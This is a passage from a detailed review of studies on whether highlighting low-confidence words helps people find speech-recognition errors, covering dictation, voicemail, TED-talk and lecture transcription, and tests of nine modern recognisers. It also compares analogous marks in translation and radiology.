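According to Vertanen, the 2002 paper's model predicted a 46% increase in speed, but participants were only 13% faster. The passages had word error rates of 10–19%, and participants had to correct every error, so they could not skip the unmarked text, where most of the time was to be saved. This probably explains much of the gap between the prediction and the result.

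In a further experiment by Endo and colleagues, ten participants corrected only the highlighted words in 44 passages and then rated each result on a five-point scale, once as an e-mail and once as an academic paper. If a middling rating counts as acceptable, the formula correctly predicted whether the result was acceptable for 72% of the 88 ratings. This is only slightly better than always predicting "acceptable", which would have been right for 58 of the 88, or 66%.

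The other 30 ratings were negative. Some passages with few remaining errors got a low rating because one of the errors was in a keyword. The formula doesn't account for this because it gives every unmarked error the same penalty.

The model also assumes that each extra false alarm adds only one second. Endo and colleagues warned that too much highlighting may cancel the gain in speed, and that the model may not hold once the editor highlights 35% or more of the correct words. They still expected highlighting to be useful for formal documents. They calculated this from the formula, using published error-detection rates for a recogniser that got 88.9% of words right, and did not test those scores with correctors.

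### Navigation stops for hands-free dictation

A jump command could matter more to people who cannot use a keyboard or mouse. They have to move the cursor by voice, which is slow, and the recogniser can misrecognise the command. In the study that Sears and colleagues cite, users spent a third of their time moving around the text.

Feng and Sears (2004), in *Using confidence scores to improve hands-free speech based navigation*, used confidence scores to choose where the cursor would stop. The user moves from stop to stop and, ideally, arrives at an error each time. If an error lies between two stops, the user needs further commands to reach it.

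Raising the threshold therefore saves some commands and adds others. In the invented transcript, raising it from 0.50 to 0.95 would leave 1 error between stops instead of 5, but the user would pass through 25 stops instead of 4. The best setting depends on how quick and reliable the command for moving to the next stop is compared with the commands for reaching a word between stops. Suhm and Myers chose the threshold that produced the fewest classification mistakes, which may not be the one that requires the fewest commands.

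Feng and Sears compared their method with a much simpler one that puts stops at fixed intervals and ignores confidence scores. Vertanen reports that, in simulations, the confidence-based stops needed only slightly fewer commands than the fixed ones. Fixed stops are hard to beat because they work equally well for errors the recogniser was sure about. With a stop at every fifth word, no error is more than two words from a stop.

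Feng and Sears also tested the confidence-based stops with real users, but did not give them the fixed stops for comparison. The trial therefore could not show whether the small advantage in the simulations would save users time.

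## Dictation with red underlining: marked and unmarked errors counted apart

The early trials of highlighting did not time the search for errors separately from the repairs or report how many errors people overlooked. Vertanen and Kristensson designed their 2008 experiment to time the search alone. They also recorded which errors each person missed, so they could compare errors the editor had underlined with those it had not.

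### Finding errors without having to fix them

The editor's red underlining deepened as confidence fell, and a wider gap meant a deletion was more likely. Vertanen, whose doctoral thesis describes the experiment in more detail, used wider gaps to make likely deletions easy to notice and quick to click. People can hit a large target faster than a small one at the same distance.

Sixteen volunteers aged 22 to 33 each read sentences aloud for about 10 minutes to adapt the recogniser to their voice. They then dictated paragraphs of newspaper text, about 20 words each, speaking the commas and full stops as words. Each person dictated 20 paragraphs with underlining and 20 without, and the order of the two conditions varied from person to person.

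Each paragraph appeared on the screen letter by letter, to encourage people to read it before speaking. After dictating it, the participant pressed a button to begin correcting, and the program replaced the original with the recogniser's version. The participant then clicked on every error as quickly and accurately as possible. The program had the correct text, so it repaired each error at the first click. Clicking on a correct word changed nothing, but the program logged it as a mistake. The underlining came from the recogniser's real scores, not from the correct text.

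Vertanen left out manual repairs because retyping would probably have taken most of the time. People might also have noticed a second error while fixing the first, which would have made it impossible to separate searching from repairing.

The automatic repair also gave participants feedback that a normal editor does not. Those who clicked on a false alarm saw that the word stayed the same and learned that the underlining could be wrong. But participants never learned which errors they had missed, so nothing in the task would have corrected any excessive trust in the text that wasn't underlined.

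Vertanen and Kristensson wanted an error rate like the one a beginner would get from a good commercial program. Vertanen tested version 9 of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a leading dictation program, on recordings of 24 beginners and measured a WER of 7.9%. Their experiment used a research recogniser, so to reach a similar rate they chose only paragraphs that stayed within its vocabulary of 5,000 common words. Its WER in the experiment was 8.5%, about a third of the rate that Suhm and Myers's participants had faced, and ranged from 4.2% to 15.9% across participants. Because of the small vocabulary, the paragraphs contained few of the unusual names and technical terms that cause many errors in real dictation.

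### Speed and errors found

Underlining made no significant difference to speed or to the share of errors that people found. Vertanen and Kristensson then divided the errors at a confidence score of 0.9, above which the red line was too pale to see, and the two groups gave very different results:

| Measure | Without underlining | With underlining | Difference | Rough 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
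| Time per paragraph | 9.0 s | 9.7 s | +0.7 s | −0.9 to +2.3 s | .372 |
| All errors found | 81% | 84% | +3 points | −4 to +10 | .388 |
| Marked errors found (score 0.9 or less) | 81% | 92% | +11 points | +5 to +17 | .001 |
| Unmarked errors found (score above 0.9) | 82% | 71% | −11 points | −24 to +2 | .085 |

In the column without underlining, "marked" errors are those that the editor would have underlined.

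The paper does not report the intervals, but its *F* values are enough to estimate them. When each person works under two conditions, the square root of *F* is the *t* statistic, and dividing the difference between conditions by *t* gives its standard error. For marked errors, *F* was 15.384, so *t* is 3.92 and the standard error of the 11-point difference is 11/3.92, or 2.8 points. With 16 people, a 95% interval extends 2.13 standard errors, or 6 points, either way.

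The gain on marked errors is therefore well established for this group, though it could be as small as 5 points or as large as 17. The estimated loss on unmarked errors is as large as the estimated gain but much less certain, since the data are compatible with both no loss and a loss of 24 points. Underlining might have saved about 1 second on a 20-word paragraph or added about 2.

Kuhn and colleagues cite this study as early evidence that confidence scores do not reliably help users. This fairly summarizes the overall result but omits the clear improvement on the marked errors.

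### How many errors had a mark

The paper does not give the share of errors that were marked, but the averages imply it. Let *s* be that share. With underlining, people found 92% of marked errors, 71% of unmarked errors and 84% of all errors, so

92*s* + 71(1 − *s*) = 84

which gives *s* = 13/21, or about 62%. This is an inference, and rounding in the published percentages alone would allow anything from 57% to 67%. It also treats averages over people as if they were averages over errors.

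The paper's other figures give a similar number. Vertanen and Kristensson report a "false accept" rate of 3.4% for errors without a visible line. If this is a share of all words, then 3.4 of the 8.5 errors in every 100 words were unmarked, and 60% of errors were marked. In the conclusion of his chapter, Vertanen instead writes that 3% of the erroneous words were not underlined. That cannot be right, because if 97% of errors had been marked, participants would have found about 91% of all errors instead of 84%.

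The editor also underlined 7.7% of the correct words. In 100 words, that makes about 5 marked errors, 7 false alarms and 3 unmarked errors. Precision was therefore about 43% and recall about 62%. Kuhn and colleagues measured roughly 50% for both in current recognisers, so the quality of the marks in the 2008 result was similar to what a corrector might see today.

Each participant dictated about 400 words per condition, which at a WER of 8.5% means about 34 errors. Applying the detection rates to these numbers gives the errors that a typical person would have missed:

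| | Errors | Missed without underlining | Missed with underlining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 21 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Unmarked | 13 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| All | 34 | 6.3 | 5.5 |

About as many errors remain in the text with underlining as without it, but more than two thirds of them had high confidence scores, compared with a little over a third without underlining. A second reader who used the same marks would get little help in finding these high-confidence errors.

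Underlining produces a gain of 11 points on marked errors and a loss of 11 points on unmarked ones, so it helps overall only if it marks more than half of the errors. Vertanen describes the editor as at a "break-even point" and expects better confidence scores to make underlining helpful overall.

### False alarms and wrong clicks

Participants did not click on everything red just to remove the lines, which Vertanen and Kristensson had worried they would do. They made an average of 4.1 wrong clicks with underlining and 5.4 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the same method as before, the 95% interval runs from 4 fewer wrong clicks with underlining to 1 more over the 20 paragraphs.

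Each participant saw about 28 false alarms in those paragraphs. Even if every wrong click had been on an underlined word, participants would have rejected about 85% of them. They had little reason to be careful, since a wrong click did no damage. In a real editor, someone fooled by a false alarm may replace a correct word with a wrong one.

It probably helped that participants had just spoken the sentences themselves, as Suhm and Myers's participants had, and could recognise when an underlined word was the one they had said.

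### Substitutions, insertions and deletions

Of all the errors, 68% were substitutions, 19% were deletions and 13% were insertions. Vertanen compared detection separately for each type:

| Type of error | Found without underlining | Found with underlining | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 81% | 85% | .15 |
| Insertion | 86% | 85% | .91 |
| Deletion | 73% | 73% | .99 |

Deletions were the hardest errors to find, and underlining the gaps did not visibly help. However, a typical participant had only about six deletion errors to find in each condition, so the experiment could have missed a useful benefit.

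Vertanen also did not separate deletions with a clear gap from those without one. If the confusion network gave a 0.95 probability that the speaker had said nothing, the gap was less than 2 pixels wide and its red line almost white. The 73% figure therefore combines deletions that the editor marked clearly with deletions it left effectively unmarked. The gaps may have improved detection of the first kind and worsened detection of the second, as seems to have happened with errors overall.

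### Did people stop checking the plain text?

Vertanen and Kristensson thought it plausible that participants had trusted the underlining and "stopped actively verifying non-highlighted words". This would explain why participants did better on marked errors but not significantly better overall.

Without underlining, participants found 82% of the errors with high confidence scores and 81% of the others. The gap between the two groups appeared only when participants could see the red lines. This rules out the explanation that high-confidence errors are harder to notice in themselves, perhaps because they fit the sentence better.

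Chance is harder to rule out. Vertanen and Kristensson divided the errors only after finding no overall effect, and anyone who tries enough divisions will eventually get a significant result. The gain on marked errors would remain significant even after a standard adjustment for 30 such comparisons, but the loss on unmarked errors is not significant even without an adjustment. The cutoff of 0.9 was reasonable because it was based on the visibility of the lines, but the experimenters judged by eye where the lines disappeared.

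Underlining very probably affected marked and unmarked errors differently, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence for the loss alone. Underlining raised detection of marked errors by 11 points and lowered detection of unmarked errors by 11, a difference of 22 points. The standard error of that difference depends on how the two changes varied together from person to person, which the paper does not report. At most, it would be the sum of the two separate standard errors, or about 8.8 points, and *p* would still be about .02. This calculation cannot confirm that people neglected the plain text, because a gain on marked errors with no loss on unmarked ones would also produce a difference.

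The times suggest participants did not neglect the unmarked words much. On paragraphs the recogniser got entirely right, people took about 0.25 seconds per word, or 5 seconds per paragraph. About 17 or 18 of the 20 words in a paragraph had no visible mark, so anyone who skipped them would have saved more than 4 seconds, unless they spent that time on the marked words instead. Participants were slightly slower on average with underlining, and the interval allows a saving of at most about 1 second.

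Judging by the detection rates too, "stopped verifying" is too strong a description of the average participant. Detection of unmarked errors fell from 82% to 71%. If participants had ignored some of these errors completely and checked the rest as carefully as before, they would have had to ignore 13% of them, or about one in eight, to produce that drop.

The average may hide large differences between people, though. The standard deviation of the detection rate for unmarked errors was 11 percentage points without underlining and 20 with it. With about 13 such errors per person, chance alone would produce a spread of roughly 11 points without underlining and 13 with it. The extra spread suggests that some participants relied heavily on the red lines and others hardly at all. Their comments fit this reading. One wrote that the underlining "rapidly identified areas that need to be read carefully",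 and another wrote "I ignored the underlining!"

A reader can also miss an error without skipping the word. Staub, Dodge and Cohen (2018), in *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading*, tracked the eyes of 51 students as they read sentences, some of which contained a repeated or missing word. After each of these sentences, the students said whether anything was wrong with it. They noticed 90% of repeated nouns, 68% of missing "the"s and only 46% of repeated "the"s. Even when their eyes had landed on both copies of "the", they overlooked the repetition a third of the time.

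Many recognition errors involve such small words, so a participant could have read every unmarked word and still missed more errors than before, because the red lines drew attention away from the rest of the sentence. Eye tracking could distinguish words that people skipped from words they read without noticing the error, but Vertanen and Kristensson recorded only clicks and times.

### Evidence from translation and X-rays

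Later experiments with other kinds of marks help to test the explanation. In the closest comparison, *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) assigned 24 professional translators to correct machine translations from English either without highlights or with one of three kinds of highlight. The most accurate kind marked every passage that at least two of three earlier translators had changed.

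Sarti and colleagues also looked at what the translators without highlights did in the passages that would have been highlighted, much as Vertanen and Kristensson had done with underlining. Their figures for the most accurate highlights imply the following shares of characters changed:

| Target language | Part of the text | Translators without highlights | Translators with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
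| Dutch | Marked | 28% | 26% |
| Dutch | Unmarked | 11% | 6% |
| Italian | Marked | 18% | 37% |
| Italian | Unmarked | 3% | 8% |

The translators into Dutch changed about the same amount of marked text whether or not they could see the highlights, but those who saw them changed only about half as much of the unmarked text. This is consistent with marks discouraging people from checking the rest. However, the translators into Italian who saw highlights made more changes in both marked and unmarked text.

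Each figure comes from only three translators, and some people edit much more than others, so neither pattern is reliable. Many of the changes were also matters of style, so making fewer changes does not necessarily mean missing errors. But Sarti and colleagues also planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and added negations, and translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these than translators without. Most of the planted errors were highlighted, so this result agrees with the gain on marked errors in 2008. No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster.

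Radiologists face a similar problem when a computer draws boxes around suspicious areas of an X-ray. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. On images where a box correctly marked a growth, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer with the boxes and looked at about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. All three read the X-rays with boxes first, so practice may partly explain why they were quicker without them.

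The boxes thus do not seem to have narrowed the search on those images. But Matsumoto and colleagues cite a mammography study in which readers looked at less of the breast when they had help from AI. Marks may widen or narrow the search depending on the task.

The three radiologists also differed greatly on the twelve images where the computer missed a growth and drew no box. In the session without boxes, they had judged 7, 8 and 5 of these images correctly. In the session with boxes, they got 8, 2 and 7 right. The one who fell from 8 to 2 was also the fastest reader and agreed with the computer on 95% of all images. Twelve images and three people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result shows how an average can hide one person who relies almost completely on the marks.

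People may choose to rely on marks, or the marks may attract their attention regardless. If people choose, a warning should help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports an experiment in which some participants got a strong warning about computer marks before searching mammograms. They missed fewer cancers than the other participants when the mark was wrong, and no more when it was right. But the marks still influenced them, even when they were told not to use the marks.

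Both causes may therefore have affected the 2008 results. Vertanen and Kristensson gave all participants the same introduction to the editor, so their results cannot be used to tell how much a warning would have helped. In the mammogram experiment, a warning seemed to reduce the harm from wrong marks without losing the benefit of correct ones, so it is worth trying in a transcript editor.

### What participants preferred

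Eleven of the 16 participants preferred the editor with underlining. On average, participants mildly agreed that the underlining had helped them find errors (4.7 out of 7), and they generally did not find it very distracting. Vertanen warns against giving these opinions much weight, because participants may have been reluctant to criticise the experimenter's own work or may have wrongly believed that they had done better with the underlining.

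The second possibility matters to anyone who chooses an editor by asking its users. Correctors see the errors that red lines help them catch but not the ones they miss in text without underlining, so underlining could feel useful even if the finished text is no better. Sarti and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. Most of their translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although translators with highlights corrected more of the planted errors.

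### Other error rates, thresholds and readers

Vertanen found that checking time per word roughly doubled as a paragraph's WER rose from 0% to 10%, with or without underlining. In a 20-word paragraph, two errors added about 5 seconds, even though the program did all the repairs. People fixed every error in 46% of the paragraphs and none in 7%. The paragraphs in the second group all had a WER below 20%, probably because worse transcripts had at least one error that was impossible to miss.

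Endo and colleagues assumed that judging a word takes 0.8 seconds, but participants here needed only 0.25 seconds per word for error-free text. With this faster speed in their model, jumping between marks and skipping the unmarked words saves much less time. For the invented 100-word transcript, the jump command would be worthwhile only if each uncorrected error counted as a loss of less than about 13 seconds, instead of 30.

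Vertanen suggests that underlining might be more useful at lower error rates. When a transcript is nearly always right, people may get used to accepting it, and an occasional red line could alert them to a word they would have passed over. But people who are used to accurate text might also more readily trust words that aren't underlined. The experiment did not cover a wide enough range of error rates to test this.

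A different threshold could also have changed the result. More underlining would have left fewer errors unmarked, but people might have begun to ignore the lines. With less underlining, each line would have deserved more attention, but people might have assumed the rest needed no proofreading. Vertanen proposed an experiment comparing several thresholds. The later paper *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024) instead used a single threshold to change how a computer reads the text aloud.

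The 2008 figures may not apply to other correctors, mainly because the participants knew the text so well. They found 81% of the errors without help, while Shafto's proofreaders, who were new to their passages, corrected only 39% of unmarked errors of meaning. Someone who starts from such a low rate has much more room to improve when errors are marked.

Underlining could have a larger or smaller effect on unmarked errors when people correct someone else's speech instead of their own. People who remember what they said may notice a wrong word even while concentrating on the red lines, and a stranger to the text has no such memory to help. But a stranger would find fewer of the unmarked errors even without underlining, so there are fewer for the underlining to make them miss. Correctors of other people's speech can usually replay the recording, which the participants in this experiment could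 not do, though replaying takes time and a corrector in a hurry may replay only the underlined words.

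## Voicemail and recorded talks: shading for people who edit transcripts

People who edit transcripts of voicemail, lectures or talks usually work on someone else's speech. Unless they are correcting live, they can replay any word they doubt, so confidence shading can show them where to listen as well as where to read.

### Grey words in voicemail transcripts

*SCANMail* (2002), by Whittaker, Hirschberg and colleagues, describes an AT&T research system of the same name that turned voicemail into text people could read and search. The recogniser got 76% of words right, but people could still often get the main points from the transcript. If a passage made no sense, they could select it and hear that part of the message.

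In *Error Correction of Voice Mail Transcripts in SCANMail*, Burke, Amento and Isenhour (2006) studied how people corrected voicemail transcripts. *Error Correction In Automatic Speech Recognition Transcripts*, a patent application by Amento, Isenhour and Stead (2007), describes an editor for such transcripts. It takes confidence scores from a word confusion network and shows words that score below 0.93 in grey instead of black. In the sample message, from a fitness centre, the grey words include "paul" for "pool" and "party" for "park".

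The application describes two ways to correct errors. In the menu editor, the user rests the pointer on "paul" for about four seconds, and a list of perhaps ten replacements appears, most probable first. The list comes from the same confusion network as the shading. In the select-and-replace editor, the user selects a phrase and types the correct one. This suits longer errors that replacing a single word would not fix, such as "looking at it's a quarter" for "located at the corner".

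Burke and colleagues compared a menu editor with one in which people typed replacements, and looked at how much audio people played back and which words they edited. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the study also tested the shading. Vertanen and Kristensson write that Burke and colleagues never treated shading as an independent variable, which would mean that no group worked without it. Vertanen's doctoral thesis names only the studies by Suhm and Myers and by Endo and colleagues as earlier work on shading for correcting text. But Kuhn and colleagues cite Burke and colleagues' voicemail study as evidence that highlighting can slightly improve accuracy without changing speed.

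Both accounts could be right if the gain came from comparing grey and black words within the same transcripts. People may have corrected a larger share of the grey errors than of the black ones, but that would be weak evidence that the shading helped, since the grey errors might have been easier to notice in any colour. Without a group that worked on unshaded text, the study cannot show how much difference the shading made.

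According to Vertanen and Kristensson, Burke and colleagues intended the shading to help people read a message quickly and ignore the doubtful words rather than check them.

### Highlighting combined with menus

Luz, Masoodian and colleagues (2008), in *Interface design strategies for computer-assisted speech transcription*, tested a more elaborate editor for recordings with several speakers, where recognisers made many errors. The editor offered menus of alternative words, let users play the audio from the text, and used each correction to adapt the system to the speaker and subject. Users liked these features, and their transcripts were more accurate.

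Sperber, Neubig and colleagues ran a larger experiment on shading and summarise the results in *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces* (2016). Their editing software highlighted doubtful passages and offered alternatives when the user selected an error. In a small trial, people missed fewer errors with it than with a plain text editor, so their transcripts were slightly more accurate, but they took slightly longer.

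Highlighting is a plausible reason for this, since it is meant to help people notice errors. But the trial compared the whole editor with a plain one, so other features could also have contributed. For example, someone who can easily replay a phrase may notice a wrong word that looked fine on the page. Sperber and colleagues blame the extra time on the editor's complexity, which could hide any time the highlighting saved.

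Menus of alternatives can also do harm. Sperber and colleagues cite one study in which the menu contained the right word for only a third of English recognition errors, and another in which people picked a poor alternative when the right one was missing. An editing program might draw someone's attention to a real error and then lead them to replace it with another error. For these reasons, Sperber and colleagues left menus out of their own experiment.

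### Coloured text above the editing box

Sperber and colleagues used four TED talks, short prepared talks for a general audience. Together the talks lasted 48 minutes and contained 6,813 words, and the recogniser's word error rate was 11.3%. A program used the confidence scores to choose 461 segments of 1 to 15 words, made up mostly of low-confidence words. People transcribed only these segments, with the rest of the recogniser's text on screen for context.

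The nine transcribers were skilled German transcribers with a background in linguistics, German computer science students, and Filipino workers who were fluent in English but had no higher education. They worked with four interfaces:

- Typing from scratch: the transcriber hears the segment and types it into an empty box.
- Post-editing: the box already contains the recogniser's text.
- Retyping: the box is empty, but the recogniser's text appears above it, coloured by confidence from black to red.
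- Post-editing with colours: the box contains the recogniser's text, and the coloured version appears above it.

The interface changed from segment to segment. Each transcriber worked on a segment only once, but assignments rotated so that different people did the same segment with different interfaces. This prevented an easy segment or a fast typist from giving one interface an advantage. The experiment produced 3,304 transcribed segments, and Sperber and colleagues removed 359 of them because the transcriber had been idle or the values were extreme.

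They analysed the rest with mixed-effects models, which estimate the effect of each interface while allowing for differences between people and materials. In its simplest form, the model treats the error rate of a finished segment as a sum:

error rate = average for the interface + adjustment for the transcriber + adjustment for the talk + adjustment for the segment + unexplained remainder

The model also lets the effect of an interface differ from one transcriber to another. These are the fitted results:

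| Method | WER | Phoneme error rate | Basic time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's text, unedited | 17.6% | 15.4% | – |
| Typing from scratch | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0.91 s |
| Retyping, with coloured text above | 14.4% | 9.2% | 0.56 s |
| Post-editing | 13.1% | 8.2% | 1.81 s |
| Post-editing, with coloured text above | 13.4% | 8.3% | 1.91 s |

The phoneme error rate counts wrong sounds instead of wrong words. Typing from scratch gave a higher word error rate (WER) than the recogniser but a lower phoneme error rate, so people's wrong words tended to sound more like what the speaker said. The high WER came largely from the Filipino group. The three methods that gave people the recogniser's text did not differ significantly in WER.

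Colouring the text during post-editing therefore made no clear difference to accuracy and had a negligible effect on time. The 0.3-point difference amounts to one extra error in about 330 words. Sperber and colleagues give no margin of error for it, so the colouring may still have helped or harmed accuracy modestly.

The experiment changed more than colour. The coloured text appeared above the box and unrolled in time with the audio, while ordinary post-editing had no moving text. A transcriber who saw a red word above had to find it again in the box. The moving text could have distracted people and cancelled a benefit from the colours, or helped them and hidden any harm the colours did.

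The choice of segments probably mattered more. The segments consisted mostly of low-confidence words, so the transcribers already knew the text was doubtful, and the colours could only show which words were more doubtful than others. Marks might help more in a full transcript, where the corrector has to find a few errors among many correct words. They might also do more harm there, because people have more unmarked text to neglect. Sperber and colleagues did not count marked and unmarked errors separately, so their results cannot confirm or contradict the pattern Vertanen and Kristensson found.

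Both kinds of post-editing left most of the errors in place. Without colours, the average WER fell by about a quarter, from 17.6% to 13.1%, which includes any new errors people introduced. Vertanen and Kristensson's participants found more than 80% of the errors, but they had just spoken the text, and the program repaired each error for them. The TED transcribers had to work out what a stranger had said in the passages that were hardest for the recogniser, and Sperber and colleagues found that people made more mistakes in those passages too.

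Highlighting can also influence the correction itself. In *Evaluating transcription tools for Shetland dialect*, an undergraduate project at the University of Edinburgh, Irvine (2023) found that highlighting significantly affected which spelling transcribers chose for words with several acceptable spellings.

### Why retyping works better on poor transcripts

Post-editing gave better results than retyping on segments with few errors, but worse results on segments with many. In the fitted model, the two methods performed equally well at a word error rate (WER) of 29%. Sperber and colleagues also calculated this crossing point for each transcriber separately and got a median of 19.5%. They suggest 20–30% as a rule of thumb, since the model assumes linear relationships that may not hold exactly.

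The likely reason is that an error survives post-editing if the transcriber does nothing. In retyping, it survives only if the transcriber types it again, which requires at least some attention to the word. But a transcriber who retypes may also mistype or mishear a word that the recogniser had right.

Suppose that post-editing leaves 65% of errors in place and spoils 2% of correct words, while retyping leaves 45% of errors and spoils 8% of correct words. These rates are invented, but they roughly reproduce the averages in the experiment. For 100 words, they give the following totals:

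| Errors before | After post-editing | After retyping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 missed + 1.8 new = 8.3 | 4.5 missed + 7.2 new = 11.7 |
| 40 | 26 missed + 1.2 new = 27.2 | 18 missed + 4.8 new = 22.8 |

When 10 of 100 words are wrong, retyping does more harm than good because it can spoil the 90 correct words. When 40 are wrong, missed errors matter more, and retyping does better. The two methods do equally well at about 23 errors.

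For all nine transcribers, the fitted error rate rose less steeply with the recogniser's WER when they retyped than when they post-edited. This consistency supports the explanation, although Sperber and colleagues did not measure attention directly. Nobody retyped from plain text, so it is also unclear whether the colours contributed. The recogniser's text probably helped by giving people a first guess at words they could not make out, which may be why retyping had a much lower WER than typing from scratch.

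Retyping usually takes longer. Sperber and colleagues fitted the time per word as

seconds per word = *b* + 3.90*t* + 0.98*e*

where *b* is the basic time in the last column of the table of results, *t* is the share of words the transcriber has to type, and *e* is the share of words that are wrong in the finished text. In retyping, *t* is always 1. For a 10-word segment with two words to type and no errors at the end, post-editing takes about 26 seconds and retyping about 45. The coloured text adds 1 second to post-editing.

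Post-editing has the higher basic time because the transcriber must check the existing text and move around in it. Retyping was faster only when post-editing would have required typing more than about two thirds of the words. Between a WER of about 25% and that point, retyping is more accurate but slower. For example, if post-editing requires typing 30% of the words, retyping takes about 50% longer.

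People may prefer to abandon a transcript at a lower error rate than the timings would justify. Sperber and colleagues cite a study of professional stenographers who said they would rather type from scratch once the WER exceeded 25%.

### What remains in the segments nobody reviewed

The transcribers skipped 47% of the words in the TED talks, or about 3,200 words. The word error rate was 2.5% in the skipped text and 21.2% in the selected segments. This works out to about 80 errors in the skipped text and 770 in the rest, so nobody reviewed the text containing roughly a tenth of the errors. That is close to what Sperber and colleagues had aimed for, since they set the selection program to cover 90% of the uncertainty that the confidence scores predicted.

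Even if the transcribers had corrected every selected segment perfectly, the 80 errors in the skipped text would have left a WER of about 1.2%. But many more errors remained in the segments they edited. If 13.1% of the words in those segments were still wrong after post-editing, that would be about 470 errors, nearly six times as many as in the skipped text.

Skipping was also efficient. At a basic time of 1.81 seconds per word, checking the other 3,200 words would have taken about 97 minutes, or 72 seconds for each of the 80 errors. Easy passages would probably have gone faster, and people would have missed some of the errors. By the reasoning of Endo and colleagues, the extra checking would be worthwhile only if correcting each error justified at least that much time. It might for a published quotation, but probably not for a transcript used for keyword search.

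### Lecturers who checked only the doubtful words

Sperber and colleagues decided which segments to skip, so the experiment cannot show whether people would accept this arrangement. For *Efficiency and usability study of innovative computer-aided transcription strategies* (2015), Valor Miró, Silvestre-Cerdà and colleagues gave 27 lecturers at a Spanish university transcripts of their own teaching videos. In the first phase, 20 lecturers each reviewed a whole transcript while the video played, which took 5.4 times the video's length on average. In an earlier study, transcribing similar videos from scratch took 10.1 times their length.

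Valor Miró and colleagues used the first phase to estimate how long each kind of word took to check. A correct word took 1.4 seconds and a wrong one 4.4 seconds. Removing an extra word took about 2.1 seconds, replacing a wrong one 4.8 and adding a missing one 5.2. Checking against a recording is therefore much slower than checking one's own dictation. Vertanen and Kristensson's participants did the latter in just under 0.5 seconds per word on average, including time spent clicking on errors.

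At these rates, a corrector would need about 161 seconds to review the invented 100-word transcript with 8 errors, and would spend 126 of those seconds on words that were already right. This makes skipping unmarked words much more tempting than in dictation.

In the second phase, the editor took the lecturers only to the words with the lowest confidence scores, usually 10–20% of the transcript, and played each one with a word on either side. Lecturers could change the share of words or switch back to full review. They used the new mode for 18 videos and switched back for 22:

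| | Doubtful words only | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 18 | 22 |
| Review time as a multiple of video length | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| WER afterwards | 8.0% | 0% (by assumption) |
| Points of WER removed per video length of review time | 4.6 | 3.9 |
| Average satisfaction, out of 10 | 7.2 | 9.1 (first phase) |

Valor Miró and colleagues conclude that the scores identified about half of the errors. The difference in WER removed per unit of time was not significant (*p* = .49), so checking only doubtful words saved time mainly because lecturers corrected less. The comparison is also slightly biased against the new mode, because the figure of zero remaining errors for full review assumes that lecturers missed none. Lecturers also chose their own mode, and those who switched back may have been more careful or had different recordings.

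A 10-minute lecture at about 160 words per minute has about 1,600 words, so a WER of 8% leaves roughly 128 errors. Checking only the doubtful words takes 22 minutes and full review takes 52, so the lecturer saves 30 minutes, or about 14 seconds for each error left in the transcript. The much wider selection in the TED experiment left only a tenth of the errors unreviewed, and finding each of those would have taken more than a minute.

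Many lecturers were evidently willing to spend more than 14 seconds correcting an error. They wanted perfect transcripts and disliked being unable to edit words outside the selected passages. They suggested using the confidence scores to show doubtful words in red while they reviewed the full transcript.

In the third phase, Valor Miró and colleagues used corrections of doubtful words to improve the rest of the transcript. Lecturers checked up to 20% of the words, and the recogniser then adapted to their speech and vocabulary and processed the video again. The lecturers' corrections lowered the WER from 28.4% to 25.0%, and the second pass lowered it to 18.7% without further work from them. A second pass can correct errors that had high confidence scores and that the lecturer never checked.

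Lecturers then reviewed the whole new transcript. After an adjustment for practice, the two steps together removed 4.7 points of WER per video length of review time, significantly more than the 3.2 in the first phase (*p* = .02). However, the adaptation used about 25 minutes of corrected speech per lecturer, most of it from the earlier phases. With only the roughly 4 minutes they had just corrected, the new pass would have lowered the WER only to 24.0%, and the gain in efficiency would not have been significant. Even with the larger gain, lecturers gave higher ratings to reviewing the full transcript once.

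## Current speech recognisers: nine systems and a live correction test

Suhm and Myers in 2001 and Vertanen in 2009 expected highlighting to work better once confidence scores improved. Recognisers have since become much more accurate, and most now use end-to-end networks. In 2025 Kuhn and colleagues tested whether errors can be found any better with the new scores, and whether marks based on them help people correct a transcript live.

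### Nine recognisers on the same recordings

Kuhn and colleagues ran 90 three-minute English recordings through nine recognisers, which gave 810 transcripts. They aligned each transcript with the correct text, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This produced 394,348 word pairs, each containing a spoken word and the recogniser's version of it. One side of a pair is empty if the recogniser added or left out a word.

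For each transcript they chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). These are the averages for each recogniser, with the standard deviation of the best threshold in brackets:

| Recogniser | WER | Best threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.87 (0.12) | 49% | 50% |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.55 (0.16) | 46% | 36% |
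| Amazon | 8% | 0.92 (0.09) | 52% | 56% |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.87 (0.09) | 49% | 64% |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.70 (0.22) | 48% | 54% |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.81 (0.10) | 55% | 59% |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.93 (0.06) | 54% | 41% |
| IBM | 15% | 0.77 (0.05) | 52% | 60% |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 (0.05) | 41% | 50% |

About half of the marks fell on correct words, and about half of the errors had no mark. These results used the best threshold for each transcript, which can't be found without the correct text, so a working editor would get less accurate marks. Whisper's best threshold varied so much between transcripts that any fixed setting would work badly for many of them.

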